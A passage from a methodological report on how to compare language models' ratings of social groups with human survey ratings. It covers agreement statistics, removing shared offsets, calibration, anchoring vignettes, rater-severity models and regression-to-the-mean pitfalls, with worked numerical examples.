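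Judd and Park extended this approach to beliefs about social groups in 1993. Their components include valence inaccuracy, a mistaken idea of how positive or negative a group's attributes are. Valence inaccuracy is closer to positivity bias than elevation is. In the earlier calculation with reverse-worded items, elevation corresponds to a difference in *a*, and valence inaccuracy corresponds to a difference in *t*.

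Research on stereotype accuracy compares beliefs with facts about a group, such as census figures. Comparing a model's ratings with survey respondents' ratings involves no such facts, so it measures how well the two agree, not how accurate either is.

### Why squared error can favour compression

A model that gave all five groups a 3.0 would have a mean squared difference of 0.50, lower than any of the three models in the example. It would have no offset, but its ratings would not show how the groups differ.

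Cronbach worked out how far apart predictions should be to keep the error as small as possible. Leaving out the level, the error is:

(model SD)² + (human SD)² − 2 × correlation × model SD × human SD

Setting the derivative with respect to the model SD to zero gives:

best model SD = correlation × human SD

A judge should therefore spread predictions as widely as the real values only if the two correlate perfectly. At a correlation of 0.8, as in model 3, the best standard deviation for the predictions is 0.57, between the model's 0.28 and people's 0.71. If the correlation is below 0.5, a judge who copies the full human spread makes larger errors than one who gives every group the same rating. Cronbach concluded that teachers should not adapt their lessons much to individual pupils unless they can judge the differences between pupils well.

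GPT-3.5's warmth ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with people's, and the human standard deviation was 0.44 (dividing by n). At that correlation, squared error is lowest when the model's standard deviation is 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33. The model's was 0.30, so its ratings were compressed compared with people's, but spreading them much more widely without improving the order would have increased the error. Anyone who picks a model or a prompt by squared error alone may therefore choose one that separates the groups too little, and has to check the spread separately.

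### What each statistic measures

The table gives seven common statistics for the invented example and the parts of the disagreement that affect each one:

| Statistic | Level | Spread | Order | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | No | No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | No | No | Ranks only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | No | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
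| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lin's concordance | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Mean squared difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute error | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between a group's model and human ratings. It is 0.8 for all three models, even though they are very different. Spread and order affect it only when a model rates some groups lower than humans do. Otherwise, it equals the offset.

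Lin's concordance turns the mean squared difference into a score with a maximum of 1:

Lin's concordance = 2 × correlation × model SD × human SD / [(model SD)² + (human SD)² + d²]

The denominator is the mean squared difference expected if the model's ratings were shuffled randomly among the groups. Lin's concordance is therefore the share of that error the model avoids by matching ratings to the right groups. Model 2 scores 0.33 because its error of 0.82 is a third lower than the 1.22 expected after shuffling.

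The intraclass correlation was designed to measure how well raters agree, and it comes in several forms. For two sets of ratings, the consistency form is Lin's formula without d², so it ignores a uniform shift but not compression. The absolute-agreement form includes the shift:

absolute agreement = 2 × covariance / [model variance + human variance + d² − (variance of the differences / n)]

Here the variances and the covariance use n − 1 as the divisor. With many groups, the result is almost the same as Lin's concordance. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) describes the intraclass correlation as the only correlation-type index that reflects level, spread and order together. That is true of the absolute-agreement form but not of the consistency form, so if a paper reports "an intraclass correlation of 0.69" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether the figure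 takes the offset into account.

### How the same ratings become excellent or poor

By a common rule of thumb, intraclass correlations above 0.9 are excellent and those below 0.5 are poor. A researcher could correctly describe model 2 as having a perfect correlation with human ratings, a consistency of 0.69 or an absolute agreement of 0.38. The correlation is relevant to claims about the order of the groups, while absolute agreement is relevant to whether the model's ratings can replace people's.

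These coefficients can differ as much in real data. For GPT-3.5's warmth ratings of the seven groups, the Pearson correlation with people's ratings is 0.75, the rank correlation is 0.39 and Lin's concordance is 0.34. The Pearson correlation is the highest because it gives extreme values a lot of weight, and both people and the model rate men and women at opposite ends of the range. The rank correlation gives more weight to the five groups in between, which the model orders poorly.

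Two ways of preparing the data can also make agreement look better. Some researchers standardise each set of ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance then depends only on the correlation, as teaching slides from the Personality Project show. It equals 2 × (1 − correlation), which is zero for models 1 and 2. The other way is to divide the distance by the largest distance the scale allows, as one of Budescu's indices does. On a scale from 1 to 5, model 3's root mean squared difference of 0.95 is only 24 percent of the maximum of 4. Average ratings of groups rarely come near the ends of the scale, so almost any model would seem to agree well by this measure.

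Lin's concordance also depends on which groups are rated. Suppose people's ratings of five groups run from 2.5 to 3.5 in equal steps instead of from 2 to 4, and a model again adds 0.8 to each. The mean squared error is still 0.64, but concordance falls from 0.61 to 0.28 because the same shift is larger relative to the differences between groups. Concordance figures from studies with different groups are therefore not directly comparable.

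A very high figure may also describe something other than agreement between a model and people. In the study of personal profiles by Mahmud and colleagues, the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation among the human raters was 0.557 for a single rater and 0.992 for the average of all 97 in one condition. The second follows from the first:

97 × 0.557 / (1 + 96 × 0.557) = 0.992

Individual people agreed only moderately, but averaging the ratings of 97 people largely cancelled out their disagreements. The figure of 0.992 means that a similar sample would produce nearly the same averages. It does not measure whether the models agreed with those averages. The relevant measure for that is the single-rater form, with the human average and the model as the two raters.

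The models' correlation with the human averages in that study was 0.98, but correlation ignores differences in level and spread. In the gender-swapped condition, the mean squared difference between the model and human averages for attractive, mixed and unattractive profiles is 0.26. About 97 percent of this comes from spread, because the models rated the profiles further apart than people did, and almost none comes from level. Lin's concordance is still 0.93 because the models' exaggeration was small compared with the differences between profiles.

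### How many groups a correlation needs

With seven groups, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to differ from zero at the 5 percent level. A lower value could easily arise if the model's order had nothing to do with people's. The threshold depends on the number of groups:

| Groups | Smallest significant rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
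| 20 | 0.45 |

The threshold for five groups can be checked by counting. Five groups can be ranked in 120 ways, and 16 of them have a rank correlation with the human order of at least 0.8 in either direction. A correlation at least as strong as Model 3's 0.8 would therefore occur by chance 13 percent of the time. With four groups, even a perfect match is not significant.

Adding respondents or repeated runs makes each group's average more precise, but it does not lower these thresholds, because the number of groups stays the same.

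Only three of the six rank correlations in Ostrow's data reach the threshold: LLaMA 2 for warmth (0.90), Gemini 1.5 for competence (0.96) and GPT-3.5 for competence (0.79). Seven groups are also too few to establish that LLaMA 2's ordering of groups by warmth is closer to people's than GPT-3.5's is. The approximate 95 percent intervals for the two warmth correlations overlap, running from 0.46 to 0.99 for LLaMA 2 and from −0.51 to 0.88 for GPT-3.5. The intervals are calculated as if the seven groups were a random sample of the groups a researcher might have chosen. They were not, so the real uncertainty about other groups may be larger.

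Even a correlation near 1 is uncertain with so few cases. Mahmud and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 across six profiles, with a 95 percent interval of 0.835 to 0.998. They also report a rank correlation of 0.886 with a p-value of 0.019, but counting all 720 possible orders gives a p-value of 0.033. The usual approximation is unreliable for six cases, and a researcher can easily use the exact count instead.

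### Matching each group but not the contrast

A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's ratings for each of two groups and still get the differences between the groups wrong. Suppose people rate one group 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 on three traits and another group 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3. A model gives the first group the same ratings and the second group 2.3, 3.2 and 4.1. Its correlation with people is 1 for each group. But the differences between the groups are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people's ratings and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the model's, so the correlation for the differences is −1.

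*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* found a milder version of this in real ratings. Straattaal ("street language") is an informal variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. In the rating task, 83 people and seven models rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on six attributes, five about the typical speaker and one about how positive or negative the variety seems. Rank correlations between people's and models' ratings of the two varieties ranged from 0.37 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1. When the difference between the varieties was compared instead, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71.

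The published averages show where the two ends of the second range come from. Each number below is the gap between the varieties on a scale from 0 to 100, and it is positive when the gap fits the stereotype of Straattaal:

| Attribute of Straattaal | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers have a migration background | 45 | 50 | −2 |
| Seen more negatively | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| Younger speakers | 42 | 22 | 29 |
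| Lower social class | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| Speakers from the urban west (Randstad) | 29 | 7 | 17 |
| Male speakers | 25 | 9 | 20 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.71 | −0.54 |

The low value for Gemma 3 12B comes largely from migration background, where the gap is largest in the human ratings and absent from the model's. With only six attributes, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant, and neither does. The human gaps are also fairly similar, from 25 to 45 points, which makes their order hard to reproduce. GPT-5 mini got the direction of the gap right on every attribute, yet its correlation, calculated from the published averages, is only 0.20.

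The two kinds of correlation also rank the models differently. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest correlation for the separate ratings but the second highest of the seven models for the differences (0.37), although both are calculated from the same averages. A claim about the difference between two groups therefore needs a correlation for the differences, even when agreement on each group is good.

Nearly half of GPT-5.1's squared error across the six gaps comes from one attribute, the evaluation. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch, while GPT-5.1 rated it only 10 points more negatively. The prompts account for a large part of this apparent positivity towards a stigmatised variety. A third of them told the models to answer as someone who speaks Straattaal, and under that instruction every model rated it above Standard Dutch. Without any such instruction, the study's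 estimates imply an average gap of about 25 points across the seven models, which is still well below people's 44.

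## Removing a shared shift and what each method assumes

A researcher who only wants to compare the gaps between groups can remove a shared shift with simple arithmetic. To estimate how people would rate groups they haven't rated, the researcher needs human ratings of some other groups. To tell whether a model tends to give high ratings in general or has a more favourable view of every group than people do, both people and the model must also rate something besides the groups.

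### Centring and standardising

Centring subtracts each rater's own mean:

centred rating of g = rating of g − that rater's mean over all groups

The researcher keeps only the groups that both people and the model rated, averages the model's ratings of each group across runs, and subtracts the model's mean over those groups. The researcher then does the same with the human ratings, averaging across respondents instead of runs. Centring each respondent's ratings before averaging gives the same result if every respondent rated every group, but not if respondents rated different groups, because someone who happened to get the least-liked groups has a low mean for that reason alone.

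The table applies this to the five invented groups from the previous section. Model 1 adds 0.8 to every human rating, and model 2 also compresses the ratings.

| Group | People, centred | Model 1, centred | Model 2, centred | All three, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.41 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.71 |
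| E | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.41 |

Centring makes model 1's ratings identical to people's. It also removes model 2's offset, but model 2 still rates group A 0.6 higher than people do and group E 0.6 lower, because its ratings are still compressed. Centring also can't restore differences between groups that were lost because ratings hit the top of the scale.

Survey researchers face the same problem with human ratings. Wilcox et al. concluded that some adjustment of thermometer ratings is probably useful in research on supporters of conservative groups but may be unnecessary in research on liberal groups.

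Centred ratings always sum to zero, so raising one group's rating lowers the centred ratings of all the others. Suppose a model gives groups B, C, D and E the same ratings as people do but rates A one point higher. After centring, the model's rating of A is 0.8 points above people's, and its ratings of the other four are each 0.2 points below.

The result can also depend on which groups the researcher includes. With all five groups, model 2's centred rating of C matches people's. Without E it is 0.15 lower than people's, and without A it is 0.15 higher. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the ratings, and report the offset next to the centred figures.

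Standardising also divides each centred rating by the rater's standard deviation, which removes the compression as well as the offset, as the last column of the table shows. It suits a study of the relative positions of groups, but not one of whether models' ratings vary less across groups than people's do, because it removes the difference in spread that such a study measures.

Standardising can also make noise look like agreement. A model that rated the five groups 3.90, 3.95, 4.00, 4.05 and 4.10 would get the same standardised ratings as people, even if the small differences were chance variation between runs. Before dividing by a small standard deviation, a researcher should check that separate sets of runs put the groups in the same order.

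### Centring 23 models

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the Giskard study mentioned earlier, centred ratings from a large set of recent models. For the study, 23 models first wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and left the others open. Across the stories, 1,580 pairs of attributes, such as "Jewish" and a financial profession, occurred together unusually often. The models and 247 people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each pair reinforces a harmful stereotype.

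A higher number here means more harm, and the ratings are of stereotypes, not groups, so they give no direct evidence of positivity towards groups. The same arithmetic still applies. On average, the models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's. Google's models gave lower ratings than people on nearly every attribute, by as much as a full point, while several OpenAI models gave ratings equal to people's or slightly higher.

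Le Jeune and colleagues subtracted each model's mean from its ratings, and the human mean from the human ratings. This removed most of the contrast between companies, but the differences between attributes remained. Models from nearly all the companies gave relatively low harm ratings to stereotypes about income, education, age and religion, and relatively high ones to stereotypes about gender.

Centring also changes the size of those differences. Before centring, the models' average ratings were 0.13 to 0.31 below people's on nine attributes and 0.12 above on gender. After subtracting the general shift of −0.11, they are 0.02 to 0.20 below on the nine attributes and 0.23 above on gender. The general shift therefore accounted for almost all of the smallest of the nine differences and hid part of the difference on gender.

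An appendix to the study gives a regression line for each model, in the form model rating = intercept + slope × human rating. The intercept is not the offset. It is the rating the line predicts where people would give a 0, which the scale does not allow. The offset follows from both numbers:

offset = intercept + (slope − 1) × human mean

The overall shift and the average line imply a human mean of about 2.7. The table uses that figure for seven of the models. It also gives each model's spread across the pairs, which equals the slope times the human spread, divided by the correlation.

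| Model | Intercept | Slope | Offset | Spread (people 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.71 | 0.61 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.38 | 0.60 | +0.3 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.2 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.87 | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.56 | 1.03 | −0.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.57 | 0.93 | −0.8 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.58 | 0.92 | −0.8 | 0.95 |

Of the 23 models, GPT-5 nano has the highest offset and Gemma 4 31B the lowest, and the two are 1.4 points apart on a scale with a range of 4. The average offset is −0.11, but few models are close to it.

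Every model's ratings are more spread out than people's, but 20 of the 23 slopes are below 1, which is easy to misread as compression. The slopes are low because the models' ratings correlate only moderately with people's (0.46 to 0.59), partly because the human averages are noisy. About eight people rated each pair, and their answers typically had a standard deviation of about 1, so each average has a standard error of about 0.36. This noise makes up over a third of the variance in the human averages and flattens any line that predicts model ratings from them. Without it, the average slope would be roughly 1.3 instead of 0.83. A slope below 1 is therefore weak evidence of compression when few people rated each item.

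### Calibrating on some groups to predict others

Calibration uses groups that both people and the model have rated to correct the model's ratings of groups that only the model has rated. The simplest version estimates the offset d from the shared groups and subtracts it:

predicted human rating = model rating − d

A fuller version also undoes the compression, by running the report's equation backwards:

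predicted human rating = human mean + (model rating − model mean) / b

For model 2, the offset d is 0.8 and the slope b is 0.4. If the model rates a sixth group 3.9, subtracting the offset predicts a human rating of 3.1, and using the slope as well predicts 3.25. Both predictions assume that the new group follows the same pattern as the first five.

Researchers can test that assumption by leaving out one group at a time, estimating d and b from the rest, and comparing the prediction with the omitted group's human rating. The table gives the results for the warmth ratings of the seven groups in Ostrow's thesis. Each figure is the root mean squared error, in points on the five-point scale.

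| Prediction for the omitted group | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rating, uncorrected | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| The model's rating minus d | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Correction with d and b | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| Regression of human ratings on the model's | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Average human rating of the other six groups | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Subtracting the offset improves predictions for all three models. Without this correction, GPT-3.5's and Gemini's ratings predict worse than the baseline in the last row, which uses no model ratings.

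Correcting the slope as well makes the predictions worse for two of the models. Dividing by b magnifies the model's errors along with its real differences, and six groups are too few to estimate b well. When women are the omitted group, Gemini's slope falls to 0.18 and the formula predicts a human rating of 6.3 on a scale that ends at 5. Regressing the human ratings on the model's ratings avoids the division and is safer, but it beats the plain offset only for LLaMA 2, and only slightly.

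With so few groups, a researcher should usually correct only the offset. A slope is worth estimating when there are enough shared groups, spread over the whole range of the model's ratings, to reduce the errors for omitted groups.

### Prediction-powered inference

Calibration predicts individual groups. If the aim is an average over many cases, a small human sample can correct the model's average and also show how uncertain the result is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula:

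corrected mean = model's mean on cases people did not rate − mean of (model − human) on cases they did

margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's ratings / N)

Here n is the number of cases people rated and N is the number that only the model rated. The margin gives a 95 percent interval.

Suppose a model rates 1,100 occupations for warmth, and people rate 100 of them, picked at random. The model's ratings of the other 1,000 average 3.9. On the shared 100, its ratings are 0.6 higher than people's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected mean is 3.9 − 0.6 = 3.3. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the corrected mean has a margin of error of 0.10. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, using them alone would give a margin of 0.16. People would have to rate about 220 occupations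 to match the corrected mean's margin.

The method removes a uniform shift completely, however large it is, and does not require the model's errors to follow any particular pattern. It mainly requires that the cases people rated represent the cases to be corrected. Suppose people had rated only groups A and B of the five-group example. On average, Model 2 rates those two groups 1.25 higher than people do, so the correction would lower its mean for the other three groups from 4.0 to 2.75. The true human mean for those three is 3.5, so the correction would turn an overestimate of 0.5 into an underestimate of 0.75.

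The model must also not have learned from the human ratings used in the correction. If its training data included a published survey, its errors may be smaller on the surveyed groups than on the others, and the correction would be too small for those other groups.

Even when the human sample is representative, adding model ratings may not improve the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the interval wider than one from the human data alone. The model ratings in StereoTales are nearly that inaccurate. The models' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.76, people's had one of 0.59, and the correlation between them was 0.64. The differences between model and human ratings therefore have a variance of 0.35, the same as the human ratings, so the basic formula would not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

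*PPI++* solves this with a weight, λ, chosen from the data:

corrected mean = human mean on rated cases + λ × (model's mean on unrated cases − model's mean on rated cases)

A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With the StereoTales figures and many unrated pairs, the best weight is about 0.5, which would cut the variance of the estimate by about 40 percent.

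### What ratings alone cannot settle

None of these methods explains why a model's ratings are higher. As with the cut points in an ordered-probit regression, a more favourable view of every group and a greater readiness to give high numbers have the same effect:

rating of g = view of g + leniency

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of the same data can separate the two quantities. Centring removes their sum.

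Removing a shared shift can also remove real opinion. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, criticise standardising each respondent's answers because it confuses differences in how people use a scale with true differences in what they report. Wilcox et al. found that respondents' views of the groups partly explain why some respondents give higher temperatures overall.

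Researchers need an outside standard to support the claim that a model has a better opinion of social groups than people do. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the example of using public records to check whether people voted. No public record shows how warm a group is, so researchers have to supply a standard.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real question. Since the description is the same for everyone, differences in its ratings should come from how respondents use the scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used five vignettes to study how much say people think they have in government. The one depicting the least say described a man without clean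 drinking water who cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

They surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party. In the raw answers, the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents did. Comparing each person's answer with that person's own vignette ratings reversed the result. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the vignette character who suffers in silence.

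With two vignettes, one low and one high, a simple formula puts every rater on a common scale:

position = (rating − low vignette's rating) / (high vignette's rating − low vignette's rating)

For group ratings, the vignettes could describe imaginary towns, one where neighbours ignore calls for help and one where they answer them. The table shows two possible results for model 2 and group A.

| | People | Model 2, lenient | Model 2, more favourable view |
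|---|---|---|---|
| Low vignette | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| High vignette | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Group A | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Position of group A | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The model rates group A 3.4 in both cases, and people rate the unfriendly town 1.5. If the model rates the town 3.2, it places the group where people do relative to the town but uses higher numbers. If it rates the town 1.5, it rates the group more favourably than people do.

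King and colleagues state two assumptions. The first, response consistency, here means that a rater uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real groups. The second, vignette equivalence, means that all raters see each vignette as describing the same level. Benjamin and colleagues report objections to the second, including that respondents may fill in missing details from their own lives.

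Response consistency is the more doubtful assumption for a chat-tuned model. Training may have made the model avoid giving low ratings to named social groups but not to imaginary towns. The vignettes would then show no leniency, and the researcher would mistake the model's caution for a favourable view of the groups. This is a realistic concern, because the 14 models that Mahmud and colleagues tested readily gave low ratings to unpleasant fictional employees.

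Researchers can partly check both assumptions. A third vignette tests whether the scale conversion works. If people give it a 3.0, the lenient version of model 2 should give it a 3.8. A very different rating means at least one assumption fails. To test response consistency, they can attach real group names to the same descriptions. If the names raise the model's ratings in general but not people's, the model probably treats named groups differently.

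### Reference items that are not about people

Benjamin and colleagues avoid judgements of people by asking respondents to rate such things as the darkness of a circle. In their survey, 3,358 people answered 18 calibration questions, some visual and some vignettes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of the average person's:

person's rating = shifter + stretcher × average rating

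The shifter raises or lowers all the ratings, and the stretcher widens or narrows the gaps between them. They correspond to the offset and slope in a comparison of models with people, but they come from items about which nobody has a social opinion.

Suppose a model rates neutral items 0.2 higher than people do and groups 0.8 higher. A general tendency to give high numbers accounts for 0.2, and the other 0.6 is specific to groups. That 0.6 may still combine a favourable view of groups with a tendency to avoid rating them low. Reverse-worded items can't separate the two either, because a model that avoids unkind answers will reject "cold" as readily as it chooses "warm".

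About three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was common to all kinds of question, and the rest depended on what the question was about. Neutral items would therefore correct only part of the difference in scale use, even among people. Many demographic groups gave similar mean answers on questions that averaged about 70, but their means diverged on questions that averaged about 55. Reference items should therefore have human ratings in the same range as those of the social groups being rated.

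### Models of rater severity

Examiners who mark essays differ in strictness, and education researchers correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits it to Linacre (1989). Adapted to group ratings, it is:

log(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = position of group − difficulty of trait word − severity of rater − threshold of k

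A trait word is difficult if raters rarely give it high numbers. Software estimates all the model's terms together, so the raters don't all have to rate the same groups, as long as enough of their ratings overlap. If one rater's severity is 0.5 lower than another's, the more lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers are about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as high.

The equation gives each group one position that all raters share, so a model with a more favourable view of every group would come out as a lenient rater. Rasch models therefore settle the identification problem by assumption rather than solving it. They also have no separate term for compression, so compression shows up as poor fit.

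Fitting people and models separately does not help, because each fit has its own zero point. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses separate fits for ratings of summaries, so it can check how well the equation describes each kind of rater but cannot directly compare their severities. Papers also differ in which direction of the scale counts as severe. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a higher "severity" means a more lenient scorer, and the language model had the highest value.

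In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put nine models on a scale fixed by human ratings of hate speech. They took the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question from an earlier survey of 11,143 people, then estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds. All nine models were more likely than the median person to mark comments as hateful.

However, a single severity for each model did not fully account for its ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and targeted group, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. At the loosest threshold they marked, 10 percent, chance alone would produce about 13. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. These terms depend on the human scores for each comment,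 so they show that the models differ from human raters, not that the models are wrong.

A model's severity also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. A severity or offset estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

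## Testing whether some groups are raised more than others

A model can raise stigmatised groups more than others without treating any group specially. In the uplift equation from the first section, a slope b below 1 raises low-rated groups more than high-rated ones. In model 2 of the five-group example, the uplift falls from 1.4 for group A, which people rate lowest, to 0.2 for group E, which they rate highest, and every remainder is zero. If the low-rated groups are also the stigmatised ones, this compression looks like favour towards them. Chance error in the human averages and a ceiling on the scale can create the same impression.

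### Compression

To separate favour from compression, a researcher compares remainders instead of uplifts. The table gives the remainders for the warmth ratings in Ostrow's thesis, next to the human ratings:

| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.13 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Lesbians | 2.64 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
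| Bisexual people | 2.88 | −0.15 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Gay men | 3.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.19 |
| Women | 3.55 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.04 |

The remainders for men are slightly negative, so the offset and compression explain all of men's large gain in warmth. Heterosexual people have the lowest warmth remainder in all three models. This could mean that the models favour sexual minorities, although gay men and bisexual people also have negative remainders in two models each, and heterosexual people's competence remainders are close to zero (+0.07, −0.09 and +0.09).

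Remainders cannot reveal favour towards protected groups (those that discrimination laws usually cover, such as religious and ethnic minorities) if people rate all of those groups low and all the others high. The fitted line then absorbs the favour. A survey therefore needs some unprotected groups that people rate low and some protected groups that people rate high. An invented example has one group of each kind:

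| Kind of group | People | Model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, rated low | 2.2 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Unprotected, rated low | 2.2 | 2.9 | +0.7 |
| Protected, rated high | 3.8 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Unprotected, rated high | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |

Among both low-rated and high-rated groups, the protected group gains 0.4 more than the unprotected one because of favour. The low-rated groups gain 0.8 more than the high-rated ones because of compression. With only the top and bottom rows, the researcher would see a single difference of 1.2 and could not tell how much came from each effect.

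### Chance error in the human averages

A group that happens to draw harsh respondents gets a human rating that is too low. Its uplift is then too high, because the uplift subtracts that same rating. Statisticians call the result regression to the mean. Its size depends on the reliability of the human averages, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between groups. If the model's shift is truly uniform, each uplift equals d minus the chance error in the human rating, so:

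slope of uplift on human rating = −(error variance / variance of human averages) = −(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.8, the slope is −0.2. Across a two-point range of human ratings, the lowest-rated group would seem to gain 0.4 points more than the highest-rated group, even though the model raised both equally.

This error has misled medical researchers. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs reported larger falls in patients who started with higher pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that even when the two measurements are unrelated random variables, the change has a slope of −1 against the starting value and a correlation of about −0.71 with it. A model that rated groups at random would therefore seem to raise the groups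 that people rate lowest the most.

The effect of chance error in the human averages depends on the number of respondents. Ostrow had 97. If their individual warmth ratings of a group had a standard deviation of 1, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.95, and chance error would produce a slope of only −0.05. The actual slopes of uplift on human warmth ratings were −0.49 to −0.56.

The simplest remedy is to split the respondents randomly into two halves, subtract the first half's averages from the model's ratings to get the uplifts, and regress these uplifts on the second half's averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so a uniform shift gives a slope of zero on average. If there is real compression, the slope is too shallow because the second half's averages are noisy. Dividing the slope by the reliability of those averages corrects this.

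Errors-in-variables regression uses all the respondents at once. In its simplest form, it divides the observed slope b by the reliability of the human averages, so a slope of 0.4 with a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.5. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* applies both ideas to an asthma treatment. Patients who took a placebo twice showed a slope of −0.153 between the first result and the change, even though they received no treatment. The slope for the real drug was −0.691, and correcting for measurement error changed it only to −0.653.

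Adding the human rating to a regression as a control does not solve the problem. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* uses simulations to show that, with the starting measurement as a control, a characteristic related to the true starting value can seem to predict change when there was none. Suppose people truly rate protected groups one point lower than others on average, the reliability within each category is 0.8, and the model raises every group equally. A regression of uplift on protected status and the observed human rating would find that protected groups gain 0.2 points less. Controlling for a noisy human rating can therefore hide favour towards low-rated groups, although ignoring compression exaggerates that favour.

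### Plotting the difference against the average

A ceiling limits the uplift of groups that people already rate high. A Bland–Altman plot, which shows each group's uplift against the average of its human and model ratings, can reveal one. A uniform shift gives a level band of points at d, compression gives a straight downward slope, and a ceiling gives a band that stays level until it bends down near the top of the scale.

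The researcher can also draw the limit itself. On a scale that ends at 5, no model rating can exceed 5, so:

uplift ≤ 2 × (5 − average of the two ratings)

With a uniform shift of 0.8, the points would reach this line at an average of 4.6. If the points bend down as they approach it, the high-rated groups may have gained less only because they were already near the top of the scale. Noise in the answers makes the bend start earlier, as in the latent-scale example.

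Plotting against the average also reduces regression to the mean, but does not always remove it. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that the correlation between the difference and the sum is zero only when both sets of measurements have the same variance. The plot is therefore a fair test when both sets are equally noisy, but a model's averages over many runs may contain almost no noise, unlike the human averages. In that case, if the model rated every group higher by the same amount and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the plot would still have a slope of about −0.12.

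### Testing for uneven uplift

The standard test asks whether the difference between people and the model varies from group to group. Statisticians call such variation an interaction, here between the type of rater and the group. A regression for it has this form:

rating = level of g + d (if the rater is a model) + extra uplift of g (if the rater is a model) + error

Under a uniform shift, every extra uplift is zero. With one uplift per group, a researcher can test this by hand:

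Q = sum over groups of (uplift of g − mean uplift)² / (standard error of the uplift)²

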